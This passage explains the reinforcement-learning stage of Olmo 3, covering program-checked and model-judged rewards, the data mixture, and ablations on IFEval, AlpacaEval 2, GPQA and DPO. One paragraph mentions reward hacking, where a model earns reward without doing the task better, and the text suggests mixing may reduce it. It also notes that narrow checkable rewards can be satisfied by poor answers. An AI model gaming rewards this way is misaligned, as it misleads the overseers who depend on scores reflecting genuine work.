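Olmo 3's RL stage uses rewards from both programs and a model judge. Programs compare mathematics answers with a reference, run test cases on code and check each constraint in precise instructions. For general conversation, Qwen3 32B scores each response between 0 and 1, sometimes with a reference answer for comparison. Conversation prompts make up 20% of the RL data for the reasoning models and 29% for the direct-answer models.

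Ettinger and colleagues tested what the mixture contributes by training the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, starting from its SFT version, on instruction-following prompts alone. As its IFEval score rose, its AlpacaEval score fell. The model trained on the full mixture reached a similar IFEval score and kept its AlpacaEval score high. The team credits the judge's reward with keeping the responses well formed. A checkable reward can therefore also be narrow, because a response can obey a word limit and a ban on commas and still be a poor answer.

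The mixture also produced lower training rewards in each subject than training on that subject alone, but the benchmark scores were no worse. Ettinger and colleagues suggest that mixing may reduce reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing the task better. A simpler explanation for the lower rewards may be that the model trained less on each of the four subjects, but that would not explain why the benchmark scores were no worse.

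During RL, the direct-answer models lost some of the AlpacaEval 2 gain they had made from DPO, even though their reward included a judge's score and conversation made up a larger share of their data. They still kept most of the gain, with the smaller model ending 19.1 points above its SFT score and the larger one 17.6. The judge used in RL was a Qwen model, which may rate responses differently from AlpacaEval 2's judge. The team also considered response length and its own impressions when choosing the final models, so it wasn't simply trying to maximise the benchmark.

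How much of DPO's advantage remains after RL depends on what the RL trains. In the earlier comparison, the team applied the same RL stage to the reasoning model with and without prior DPO. The two versions finished level on OMEGA, a mathematics test that the RL data directly targets, and the version without DPO nearly caught up on AIME 2025. The DPO version kept its lead on AlpacaEval 2, where RL did little to improve scores. It also finished 7.5 points ahead on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, where RL without DPO had lowered the score from 45.8 to 42.7.
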